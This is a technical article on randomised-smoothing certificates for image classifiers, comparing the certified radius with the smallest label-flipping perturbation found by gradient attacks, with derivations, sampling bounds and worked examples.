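# Finding the smallest perturbation that flips a randomised-smoothing classifier, and comparing it with the certified radius

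## The certified radius and the smallest adversarial perturbation

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into a second classifier whose label provably stays the same under every sufficiently small change to its input. It addresses a weakness that researchers have known in neural networks since about 2013. An adversary can usually alter a correctly labelled photograph so that the network labels it wrongly, even though a person cannot tell it from the original. The difference between the two images is an adversarial perturbation.

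Early defences trained networks to resist such perturbations and then tested them against known attacks. Passing these tests did not show that a network would resist other attacks, and most of the defences later failed against stronger ones. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. Some certification methods are exact, meaning they determine whether a label-changing perturbation of a given size exists. Others are conservative, meaning they either prove that none exists or give no answer, sometimes even when none exists. When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reviewed the field in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), exact methods had not scaled past networks of moderate size, whereas randomised smoothing worked on full-resolution photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Randomised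 smoothing is conservative, so the distance it certifies can be smaller than the distance at which the label really changes. The only direct way to learn how much smaller is to search for a perturbation that changes the label.

### Two classifiers and three distances

Size here means the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length. The norm ‖δ‖ of a perturbation δ is the square root of the sum of the δᵢ², where δᵢ is the change to coordinate i of the input. Cohen and colleagues note that, for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1 could change one pixel value by its whole range of 255 grey levels, 100 pixel values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 by 8 levels each.

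Randomised smoothing starts from a base classifier f, which takes an input x and returns a label. It can be any classifier, but is usually a neural network. The noise ε is a random vector whose coordinates are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and a fixed standard deviation σ, called the noise level. At x, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to return on the noisy copy x + ε. A label's vote probability is the probability that f returns that label on a noisy copy, written p, or p(x) where the input matters. With two labels, g returns whichever has p above one half and is undefined at an exact tie.

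The noise is far larger than the perturbations considered here. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 coordinates, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of σ√d, about 194. The radii that smoothing certifies at this noise level are around 1. The base classifier therefore has to classify heavily corrupted images, and practitioners normally train it on images with the same noise added. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show that without this training, the fraction of images that smoothing can certify falls sharply on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

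An attack on g searches for a perturbation δ such that g(x + δ) differs from g(x). An untargeted attack accepts any other label. A targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance, so its shortest solution cannot be shorter than the shortest untargeted one. With only two labels, the two tasks are the same. Many attacks fix a budget for ‖δ‖ and try to maximise the classifier's error within it. A minimum-distortion attack instead minimises ‖δ‖ subject to the label changing, so the size of the perturbation it finds can be compared directly with the certified radius.

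The quantity that both sides are trying to pin down is the true robust radius,

r* = inf { ‖δ‖ : g(x + δ) ≠ g(x) },

the distance from x to the nearest place where g gives another label, or infinity if there is no such place. For a neural network nobody can compute it exactly. Terminology varies between papers: Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, define the same infimum, call it the certified radius, and describe what smoothing computes as a lower bound on it. Here the certified radius R is the lower bound, the distance within which a proof rules out any change of label. An attack that succeeds supplies a bound from the other side, because the length of any label-changing perturbation is at least r*. Call the shortest length an attack has found the attack distance. Then

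R ≤ r* ≤ attack distance.

The certified radius R is a lower bound on r*, the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and the attack distance is an upper bound. The lower bound needs a valid proof, and when R comes from sampling, it holds with a stated probability. The upper bound needs a change in the label of the smoothed classifier g itself, not just in a sampled estimate of it. The gap ratio is the attack distance divided by R. A ratio of 1 would determine r* exactly. A ratio of 2 is ambiguous, because the attack may have found the nearest label change, in which case R is only half of r*, or R may be almost equal to r* and the attack distance about twice r*.

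### The theorem

Take an input x at which f returns the label A with probability pA on noisy copies, and the runner-up label B with probability pB. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

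The guarantee holds for any f, and it still holds if we replace pA with a smaller value and pB with a larger one, so it can be used with estimates. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of this type using differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had proved a stronger one using information theory, but both gave smaller radii for the same probabilities.

With two labels, pB equals 1 − pA. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the two terms are equal and the formula becomes

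R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where p > 1/2 is the vote probability of the winning label. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 it gives 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof for two labels compares two random points, X and Y, drawn from Gaussians with noise level σ centred at x and x + δ, where δ is a fixed perturbation. Let S be the set of points that f labels A. We know only that X lands in S with probability p. The label of g survives the perturbation if Y lands in S with probability above one half, so we need to find the smallest possible P(Y ∈ S) over all sets S with P(X ∈ S) = p.

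This is a packing problem. Every small patch of space contributes some probability under X and some under Y, and the worst S collects a total of p under X while taking on as little as possible under Y. It should therefore consist of the patches where the ratio of Y's density to X's density is lowest. For two Gaussians of equal spread that ratio at a point z is

exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

which depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), that is, through how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The patches with the lowest ratio are the ones furthest back against the direction of the perturbation. They form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

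H = { z : δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p) }.

The constant on the right makes P(X ∈ H) equal to p because the component of the noise along δ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, turns the packing intuition into a proof. Write t for the density ratio on the boundary of H. Inside H the ratio is at most t and outside it is above t. For any S with P(X ∈ S) = p, the part that S and H share cancels in the difference, and

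P(Y ∈ S) − P(Y ∈ H) = P(Y ∈ S outside H) − P(Y ∈ H outside S)
≥ t [ P(X ∈ S outside H) − P(X ∈ H outside S) ]
= t [ P(X ∈ S) − P(X ∈ H) ] = 0.

So no set S does worse than the half-space. The half-space's own probability under Y follows from moving the centre of the Gaussian a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary:

P(Y ∈ H) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This lower bound exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the theorem. In the running example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the vote probability is at least 0.908 at a distance of 0.5 from x and at least 0.628 at a distance of 1. The bound falls to one half at a distance of 1.163.

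The signed margin of a fixed label is h(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p(x)), where p(x) is the label's vote probability. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides of the last display and multiplying by σ shows that moving the input by δ lowers h by at most ‖δ‖. Swapping the roles of the two points shows that h also rises by at most ‖δ‖. The margin is positive where g returns the label, zero on the decision boundary of g and negative beyond it. An attack must bring h from its starting value R down to zero, so it must move the input a distance of at least R. Cohen and colleagues note that two later papers proved this smoothness property more generally, for any function with values between 0 and 1 in place of a classifier's vote, and that the theorem follows from it.

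With more than two labels, the proof compares A with each rival label separately. One half-space bounds the probability of A at x + δ from below, and a second one, on the far side, bounds the probability of the rival from above by Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ is the R of the general formula. The proof therefore also gives a separate radius for every target of a targeted attack. g cannot return a label with vote probability p′ within (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(p′)) of x. With pA = 0.6, a label with probability 0.1 is excluded up to 0.77σ and a label with probability 0.01 up to 1.29σ.

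### What "tight" means

The bound is exact for a linear classifier, which is the kind the proof constructs. Let f(x) = sign(wᵀx + b), whose flat boundary lies at distance d = |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖ from x. A Gaussian centred on one side of a flat boundary has more than half its mass on that side, so g agrees with f everywhere. The vote probability at x is Φ(d/σ). Substituting this into the formula for R cancels σ and gives R = d, the true distance to the boundary. Therefore R = r*, and a perturbation slightly longer than R, directed straight at the boundary, changes the label.

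Cohen and colleagues describe their bound as tight, meaning that nobody who knows only the vote probabilities at x can prove a larger radius. Their second theorem shows that for any δ longer than R, one can construct a base classifier that has the observed probabilities at x but for which g(x + δ) is not A. The theorem does not imply that the label changes just beyond R for the network actually in use. That network's decision regions may look nothing like the half-space, and then g may keep its label much further out. The paper distinguishes the two senses of tightness in a footnote, since linear classifiers also satisfy the stronger one, in which the label does change just beyond R.

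An example in the same paper's appendix shows how far apart R and r* can be. Inputs lie on a line, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns −1 on a short interval [−t, t] around zero and +1 everywhere else. With t = 0.613, a noisy copy of x = 0 falls outside the interval with probability 0.54, so g returns +1 there and the certified radius R is Φ⁻¹(0.54), or 0.1. A Gaussian of fixed width puts the most mass on an interval when it is centred on that interval, so −1 is most probable at x = 0, and moving x in either direction only increases the majority for +1. The smoothed classifier therefore returns +1 on the entire line, and r* is infinite. Shrinking the majority at zero further can make R as small as one likes while r* remains infinite.

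No attack on that classifier could succeed, however strong. Real networks lie somewhere between the flat boundary and this enclosed island, and finding out where takes experiments. Cohen and colleagues first tried to measure this by running a gradient attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier at radii well beyond R. A larger certificate for the same network must use information beyond the vote probabilities at x, and such certificates exist.

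### From votes to a radius: CERTIFY

The theorem assumes that p is known. A neural network has no formula for p, so it has to be estimated by adding noise to the input, running the network many times and counting how often it returns each label. Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY procedure uses these counts to produce a label and a radius in four steps. Both are correct with probability at least 1 − α, where the user sets the failure probability α.

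1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate. Their experiments used 100 copies.
2. Draw a fresh, much larger batch of n copies and count the number k that receive the candidate label. The usual n is 100,000.
3. From k and n, compute a lower confidence bound q on the candidate's vote probability, valid with probability 1 − α. The usual α is 0.001.
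4. If q is above one half, return the candidate label and R = σΦ⁻¹(q). Otherwise abstain.

The procedure uses two batches because choosing a label and measuring its support on the same votes would favour a label that got extra votes by chance. With a fresh batch, the label is fixed before counting starts, so k is a binomial count. A wrong choice in step 1 does little harm to reliability. If the candidate is not the label of g, its vote probability is at most one half, so q exceeds one half with probability at most α, and the procedure normally abstains. In practice f tends to put most of its votes on a single label, so 100 copies are enough to find it.

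Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a construction from 1934. It asks which values of p are compatible with the count. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines it as

q = inf { p : P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) > α },

the point below which every p makes a count of k or more too improbable, with probability α or less. A miniature case shows the behaviour: with two samples and α = 0.05, the lower bound is 0 after no votes, 0.025 after one and 0.224 after two. Two votes out of two is weak evidence, and the bound treats it as such. For computation, q is the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, a function in any statistics library.

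Return to the example with σ = 0.5, and suppose that 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the candidate label. The observed share is 0.99, the lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.98899, and the certified radius is about 1.145, where a known p of 0.99 would have given 1.163. Sampling has cost 1.6 per cent. The cost varies with the count:

| Votes out of 100,000 | R if the share were exactly p | R from the lower bound |
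|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.127 | 0.120 |
| 99,000 | 1.163 | 1.145 |
| 99,900 | 1.545 | 1.500 |
| 100,000 | unbounded | 1.906 |

At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the loss is a few per cent over most of the range, too little to explain a gap ratio of 1.5 or 2, but in the last row it is the largest factor.

The failure probability applies to each input separately, so certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 at α = 0.001 could produce up to ten overstated radii on average. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for this and applied it to 500 ImageNet images, where the corrected and uncorrected curves almost coincided. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. An attack distance below R can therefore have several causes, including an unlucky draw of the noise and rounding error.

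The certified radius R applies to g, which takes the majority vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, while a deployed system uses a finite number. An adversary who stays just inside R can push the vote close to an even split. The prediction procedure in the same paper returns a label only when that label's lead is statistically clear, so it will then often abstain. Abstaining does not contradict the certificate or count as a change of label.

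### The ceiling that sampling imposes

Suppose f returns the label A on every input whatsoever. Then p = 1, g never changes its label, and r* is infinite. CERTIFY cannot find this out. After n votes out of n, the bound q is the value of p at which a unanimous count has probability exactly α. That is pⁿ = α, so q = α^(1/n), and the largest radius the procedure can ever return is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, q is 0.999931 and the ceiling is 3.81σ. The ceiling rises very slowly with n. At the same α, it is 1.50σ for 100 samples, 2.46σ for 1,000, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 4.35σ for a million. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying 4σ takes about 10⁵ samples, which is the right order of magnitude; the formula gives about 218,000. For 5σ it gives 24 million. Changing α has little effect. At n = 100,000, cutting it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

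The ceiling is visible in published results. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, where the ceiling is 0.95, Cohen and colleagues certified 25 per cent of test images as correctly classified at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.0. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, where the ceiling is 1.91, the figure fell from 29 per cent at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0. The ceiling caused these drops to zero, not a sudden increase in the classifiers' fragility. Raising σ to 1.0 on ImageNet moved the ceiling to 3.81, and 19 per cent of images were certified at radius 2.0. However, it also reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 57 to 44 per cent.

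Voráček traces the same cliff to a defect of the Clopper–Pearson bound. A count of n votes has only n + 1 possible values, so the bound cannot have a failure probability of exactly α at every p. For p above α^(1/n), its failure probability is zero, which makes the bound more conservative than the user asked for. He adds one uniformly random number W to the calculation, which gives a bound with failure probability exactly α at every p, and he proves that this bound is the best possible. For a unanimous count, the new bound is (α/W)^(1/n). With W = 0.5, the largest certifiable radius rises only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, so the cliff is less abrupt but stays in roughly the same place.

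The number of samples puts a ceiling on the certified radius, which can inflate the gap between that radius and the distance at which an attack succeeds. If all 100,000 votes agree on an image at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.906. If an attack changes the label at distance 4, the gap ratio is 4/1.906, about 2.1, but more samples would reduce it by an unknown amount. Images at the ceiling are also the ones that g classifies most securely, so an average gap ratio that includes them mixes the effect of a limited sampling budget with a property of the guarantee.

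### The shortcut for many labels

CERTIFY sets pB = 1 − q instead of estimating pB, because the runner-up's share of the votes cannot exceed 1 − pA. The general formula then reduces to σΦ⁻¹(q), the two-label radius, for any number of classes. This one-sided radius equals the general one when there are two labels, and with more labels it is still valid but may be smaller. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) restates this inequality while examining the released code of a method called AuditVotes, whose multiclass routine still uses the one-sided form.

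Cohen and colleagues justified the shortcut by observing that the votes that did not go to the top label usually went to one runner-up. When those votes spread over many labels instead, the shortcut gives a much smaller radius. With pA = 0.6 and four other labels at 0.1 each, the general formula gives 0.77σ and the shortcut 0.25σ. With pA = 0.45 and no other label above 0.1, the general formula still gives 0.58σ, but the shortcut yields no certificate because the top label lacks an absolute majority. For a CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1, Voráček measured an average certified radius of 0.50 with the shortcut and 0.61 with the two-probability version, about a fifth more. On a problem with many classes, using the shortcut inflates the gap ratio by that much, before any effect of attack strength or the shape of the decision regions. This is one reason to begin with two labels.

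Bounding pB separately means dividing α between the bounds. Voráček splits it between A and the most frequently observed rival. He argues that the true runner-up cannot have been observed more often than that rival, so an upper bound computed from the rival's count is at least as large as one computed from the runner-up's. Delattre and colleagues reject a two-way split as statistically unsound, cite a counterexample, and divide α by the number of classes, or by a smaller number of groups after merging the rare labels. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on when the top label is chosen. If an earlier batch has already fixed it, as in CERTIFY, only two bounds can fail, and Voráček's argument holds. If the same counts are used both to choose the top label and to bound its probability, any class may have had the highest count by chance, and a two-way split can fail. *Integrating uncertainty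 quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) avoids this problem by choosing both the top label and the runner-up from a first batch and computing the two bounds from a second. It returns to the shortcut whenever the first batch does not identify a runner-up with confidence.

### Cheaper estimates of the radius

Certifying a single ImageNet image with one hundred thousand passes through the network took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would need over 1,500 GPU-hours at that rate. Stopping the sampling early can reduce this time. Voráček replaces the single confidence bound with a sequence of bounds, one after each sample, that are all valid together with probability 1 − α. Sampling can then end as soon as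 the bounds settle whether the image is certifiable at the chosen radius, and the guarantee is of the same kind as with a single bound. His best variant needed 531 samples on average to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is certifiable at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method.

Two proposals from 2026 eliminate the noisy passes through f during certification. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote probabilities from the clean image. They compare its predictions with sampled lower bounds on a held-out set to derive a single safety margin, which they subtract from every later prediction before applying σΦ⁻¹. Certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of standard sampling, and the computation saved exceeded that used for training after roughly 100,000 queries. The guarantee holds with the stated probability on average over new inputs from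 the same source as the held-out set, whereas Clopper–Pearson limits the error at each input individually.

Lin and colleagues approximate the network's response to noise by a linear expansion around x, convert the result into a distribution over class probabilities, and sample from that distribution. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this ran up to 494 times faster than standard certification. Because the samples come from the approximation, the confidence bound limits only the error from sampling it. How close the approximation is to the actual votes of f rests on their theoretical argument. Someone who wants many approximate radii quickly may accept that. It is awkward for a gap ratio, because R ≤ r* would then depend on the quality of the expansion, and an attack distance below R could mean merely that the expansion was poor at that input.

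## Deriving the smallest perturbation for a binary classifier

With two labels, one function decides whether a perturbation succeeds: the vote probability of the label that g returns at x. Write f(z) = 1 where the base classifier returns that label and f(z) = 0 elsewhere, so that p(x) = E[f(x + ε)]. The smallest adversarial perturbation solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to p(x + δ) ≤ 1/2.

At the solution, p is exactly one half and the vote is tied. Going slightly further in the same direction normally flips the prediction, so the minimum equals r*. The exception is when p touches one half and rises again. For images, δ must also keep every pixel value within its legal range. This constraint is not part of the theorem, and adding it to the attack can lengthen the smallest perturbation but not shorten it.

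*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) instead defines an attack as any point within a chosen distance of x at which g returns a different label. It measures the attack's strength by the radius that CERTIFY returns around the new point for the new label. With two labels and a known p, the strength is −h at that point. Since h cannot change by more than the distance travelled, a perturbation of strength s has length at least R + s, and the smallest perturbation has strength zero. Minimising length therefore conflicts with maximising strength. The closer an attack comes to r*, the more evenly the votes split and the more samples it takes to confirm that the label has changed.

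### The condition at the optimum

In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) write the vote probability p as the convolution of f with the noise density. Although f jumps between 0 and 1, convolving it with a Gaussian makes p differentiable everywhere, so we can use calculus on the constraint.

Suppose δ is the shortest solution and ∇p is not zero at x + δ. Minimising ½‖δ‖² on the surface p = 1/2 with a Lagrange multiplier λ gives

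δ = −λ∇p(x + δ), with λ > 0.

The smallest perturbation δ runs from x to the point where a sphere growing around x first touches the decision boundary of g. The sphere and the boundary share a tangent plane at that point, so δ is perpendicular to the boundary and parallel to ∇p there. If δ met the boundary at a slant, moving its end point along the boundary would shorten it.

We can check a finished attack by computing the cosine of the angle between δ and −∇p at its end point. If the cosine is well below 1, a shorter perturbation exists nearby. A cosine of 1 does not prove that δ is the shortest perturbation, because the cosine is also 1 at points where the boundary is only locally nearest to x, and at the farthest point of a closed boundary around x.

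### The gradient of the vote probability

Substituting z = x + ε moves x out of f and into the Gaussian density:

p(x) = ∫ f(z) (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp( −‖z − x‖²/(2σ²) ) dz.

Differentiating the density with respect to x multiplies it by (z − x)/σ². Changing the variable back gives

∇p(x) = E[ f(x + ε) ε ] / σ².

Salman, Yang and colleagues identify this step as Stein's lemma in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), and point out that it holds for hard votes as well as for class probabilities. The formula averages the noise vectors on which f keeps its label. If f loses votes mainly on one side of x, the average points to the other side, and −∇p points to the side where f loses votes. The formula does not require the derivative of f, so an attacker who can only query f could in principle use it, though estimating the average from samples is difficult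 in high dimension.

The same formula limits the size of the gradient. Let u be a unit vector. Then Z = uᵀε/σ is a standard Gaussian variable, and the component of ∇p along u is E[f(x + ε) Z]/σ. With p fixed, this component is largest when f = 1 exactly where Z is largest, so the extreme case is again a half-space. Writing φ for the standard Gaussian density, the average of Z over that half-space works out as φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), and therefore

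‖∇p(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, give the same maximum and note that a linear classifier attains it.

Now apply the chain rule to the signed margin h = σΦ⁻¹(p). The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so

∇h = σ∇p / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), and ‖∇h‖ ≤ 1.

This is the differential form of the earlier smoothness property of h, with equality when f is a half-space. Salman and colleagues used that property to prove Cohen and colleagues' theorem more briefly.

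### Why attack the margin instead of the probability

The constraints p ≤ 1/2 and h ≤ 0 are equivalent, but a linear approximation works much better on h than on p. In the running example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the gradient of p has length at most 0.0533, while at the decision boundary it can reach 0.80. If f is a half-space, the boundary is exactly 1.163 away. Extrapolating p down to 1/2 at its starting slope gives a distance of 0.49/0.0533 ≈ 9.2, nearly eight times the true distance. The margin h decreases linearly, so extrapolating it gives exactly 1.163.

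Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2017, a standard minimum-distortion attack on ordinary networks, replaces the constraint with a penalty. The original penalises a difference between the network's class scores. Applied to the margin of g, the same idea is to minimise

‖δ‖² + c·max(0, h(x + δ)),

and to search for the smallest constant c at which the attack succeeds. The half-space shows what c does. A perturbation of length t aimed straight at the boundary costs t² + c(R − t) as long as t is below R, and the minimum lies at t = c/2. With R = 1.163, setting c = 1 leaves the attack stranded at a distance of 0.5, and any c above 2.33 takes it to the boundary. For a general classifier, the minimisation can settle on the nearest boundary point only if c is at least 2r*/‖∇h‖, with the gradient taken at that point. The attacker knows neither quantity in advance, which is why the method needs a search.

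### The Newton step

A more direct method approximates h near x by a linear function and solves for its zero. The shortest δ with h(x) + ∇h(x)ᵀδ = 0 is

δ = −h∇h / ‖∇h‖²,

and its length is R/‖∇h‖, since h(x) = R when p is known. Dividing by R gives 1/‖∇h‖ as a first estimate of the gap ratio, available before any search. The estimate is never below 1, and for a half-space it equals 1, because a single step lands on the boundary at a distance of R.

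Repeating the step from each new point leads to the boundary in favourable cases, but in more than one dimension it need not lead to the point nearest x. To aim for that point, approximate h around the current point y and choose the point on the approximate boundary that is closest to the original x:

δ = [ ∇h(y)ᵀ(y − x) − h(y) ] ∇h(y) / ‖∇h(y)‖².

The next y is x + δ. If the sequence converges, h is zero at the limit and δ is parallel to ∇h there, so the limit meets the condition for an optimum. In one dimension, the two versions are the same.

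### A slab, where the linear estimate is wrong

Let f = 1 on the slab |z| < 1, where z is one coordinate of the input and the others do not matter, and let σ = 0.5. Noise can now push a copy of x out through either wall, and

p(x) = Φ(2(1 − x)) + Φ(2(1 + x)) − 1.

Smoothing barely moves the boundaries from the walls, since p reaches one half at z = ±0.99996. From x = 0.3 the vote probability is 0.9146, which gives R = 0.685. The nearer boundary is 0.700 away, so the certificate is almost exact. The first Newton step is less accurate, because moving towards the near wall loses votes there but regains a few at the far wall, which reduces ‖∇h‖ to 0.872. The step is therefore 0.786 long and ends at z = 1.086, beyond the boundary. The label has changed there, so 0.786 is a valid attack distance, though 12 per cent too long. Outside the slab the far wall has almost no influence and h is very nearly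 1 − z, so the second step returns to z = 1.000, within 0.0001 of the boundary, and reduces the attack distance to 0.700.

The estimate gets worse towards the middle of the slab:

| Starting point | R | r* | r*/R | Length of ∇h | First step | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.400 | 1.003 | 0.990 | 0.403 | 1.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.685 | 0.700 | 1.022 | 0.872 | 0.786 | 1.147 |
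| 0.05 | 0.839 | 0.950 | 1.132 | 0.222 | 3.782 | 4.505 |
| 0 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 1.183 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

At x = 0 the effects of the two walls cancel and the gradient vanishes, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves, even though the label changes only 1.0 away. A small random displacement before the first step solves the problem in this example. From z = 0.05 the gradient points towards the near wall, the first step overshoots to z = 3.83, and the next one returns to the boundary. On a real network, a step that long would go far beyond where the linear approximation holds, so an attacker would limit its length. Besides the displacement, the penalty method needs c to be at least about 0.44, because below that the ‖δ‖² term pulls the slightly displaced start back to zero.

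A random displacement helps less in high dimension because it spreads over all the coordinates of the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a displacement of length 0.5 typically moves the image by only 0.009 along the one direction that matters for the slab. An exact gradient would still point the right way from there, but sampling noise could easily hide it.

Random starts can also lead an attack to a boundary that is not the nearest one. An attack on x = 0.3 that starts at z = −0.2 reaches the boundary at −1.0 and gives a perturbation of length 1.300. This end point satisfies the optimality condition, with a cosine of 1, but its gap ratio is 1.90, while the true r*/R is 1.02. The usual remedy is to run the attack from several starting points and keep the shortest perturbation.

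For the slab, the ratio r*/R at x = 0 increases with the noise level, from 1.04 for σ = 0.25 to 1.18 for σ = 0.5. With σ = 1, the region where g returns the label shrinks to |z| < 0.933, R drops to 0.475, and the ratio rises to 1.96. The ratio exceeds 5 with σ = 1.4, and the region disappears above σ = 1.48. Pal and Sulam describe the same shrinkage for isolated regions of one class, each of which contracts under smoothing independently of the others. When the noise is small compared with the width of the region, each wall acts like the boundary of a half-space, and R stays close to r*.

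### What a small gradient implies

Levine and colleagues prove that, among all base classifiers with given values of p and ‖∇p‖ at x, none brings the label change closer to x than a slab with walls perpendicular to the gradient. Their second-order certificate is the distance from x to the label change for that slab. Any classifier with σ = 0.5, p = 0.9146 and ‖∇h‖ = 0.872 at its input therefore keeps its label within a radius of 0.700, while the ordinary certificate guarantees a radius of 0.685. When the gradient norm is at its maximum, the slab becomes a half-space and the two certificates agree.

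Even a gradient of zero increases the certified radius by only a limited amount. The gradient cancels if f returns the other label in two half-spaces on opposite sides of x, so these regions don't have to surround x. At p = 0.99 the radius rises from 2.33σ to about 2.58σ, and at p = 0.6 from 0.25σ to 0.68σ. Levine and colleagues call the possible benefit relatively small, and regard this as a negative result for the whole approach. The limit also matters for attacks, because the Newton estimate goes to infinity as the gradient vanishes, while the label may change only slightly beyond R.

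The estimate can also be too low. In a one-dimensional example from the appendix of Cohen and colleagues, the base classifier returns −1 only on [−0.613, 0.613] and the smoothed classifier returns +1 everywhere, so r* is infinite. With σ = 1 and x = 2, R is 1.417 and ‖∇h‖ is 0.953, which gives an estimated gap ratio of 1.05. The Newton step ends at z = 0.51, where +1 still has 59 per cent of the vote, and no further step can change the label. The gradient at x = 2 is close to that of a flat boundary at the interval's edge, and it contains no information about what lies beyond that edge. So 1/‖∇h‖ is neither an upper nor a lower bound on r*/R, and it is evidence about the gap only when the search it starts reaches a label change.

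Levine and colleagues also plotted both certificates for the Swiss Roll, a two-dimensional data set in which two classes spiral around each other, using 100 million noise samples per estimate. In many places the certified discs of the two classes nearly touched. The decision boundary has to pass between such discs, so R is close to r* for those points. The second-order radii were noticeably larger mainly for points deep inside the class that the other surrounds, where the gradient is small.

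### A standard gradient attack on CIFAR-10

Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, uses binary classification to compare certificates but does not derive an attack for it. He tested how tight his own certificate was on 400 CIFAR-10 images, using projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Gradients from single noisy copies of an image were so erratic that the attack converged extremely slowly, so he averaged each gradient over 1,000 copies. The adversarial perturbations he found had norms 2 to 2.5 times the certified radius. He writes that one cannot tell from this result whether the bound is loose or the attack is suboptimal.

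Part of that factor comes from the choice of certificate. Hayes bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and sets the runner-up's probability to 1 − p. In terms of the noise's standard deviation σ, his radius is then

σ√( −ln(4p(1 − p)) ).

At p = 0.99, his radius is 1.80σ, while the tight radius of Cohen and colleagues, σΦ⁻¹(p), is 2.33σ. The tight radius is 25 to 33 per cent larger than his over the range of p that 100,000 samples can certify. Attacks at 2 to 2.5 times his radius are therefore at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the tight radius. The question he left open applies to this remaining gap.

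### Flipping training labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) studies a binary problem in which the attacker can calculate the best perturbation directly. The attacker changes training labels but not the test image, and the size of the perturbation is the number of labels changed. The base classifier is an entire training run. It takes the n training labels as input, fits a linear model by least squares and predicts the class of one test image. The noise flips each training label independently with probability q, and the smoothed classifier is meant to return the majority prediction.

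With least squares, the model's score is a linear function of the training labels. If y is the vector of these labels, each 0 or 1, the score is αᵀy, where the weights α depend only on the images. The model predicts class 1 when αᵀy ≥ 1/2, so the label vectors that give class 1 lie in a half-space whose normal, α, the attacker knows. Flipping label i moves the score by |αᵢ|, up or down depending on the label. The attack first flips the label that pushes the score furthest towards the wrong class, then the next most effective one, until the prediction changes.

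Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this order is optimal for reducing the true vote probability. Their classifier bounds that probability with Chernoff's inequality instead of computing it, so they caution that a different attack might exploit slack in the bound. Chernoff's inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent terms is far from its average. The caution seems unnecessary for the predicted label, because the algorithm takes the label from the sign of the parameter that optimises the bound, and that sign is positive exactly when the average score under the noise exceeds 1/2. Each flip moves the average by (1 − 2q)|αᵢ|, so for fixed weights, flipping the most effective labels first changes the prediction with the fewest flips.

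The number of flips the method certifies is the whole part of

−ln(4p(1 − p)) / ( 2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) ),

whose numerator also appears in Hayes's radius. The formula explains why the method uses an analytical bound instead of sampling. At q = 0.3, a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples would certify at most 12 flips at the usual failure probability. Certifying 1,000 flips requires a vote probability within about 10⁻²⁹⁵ of 1, which sampling cannot establish.

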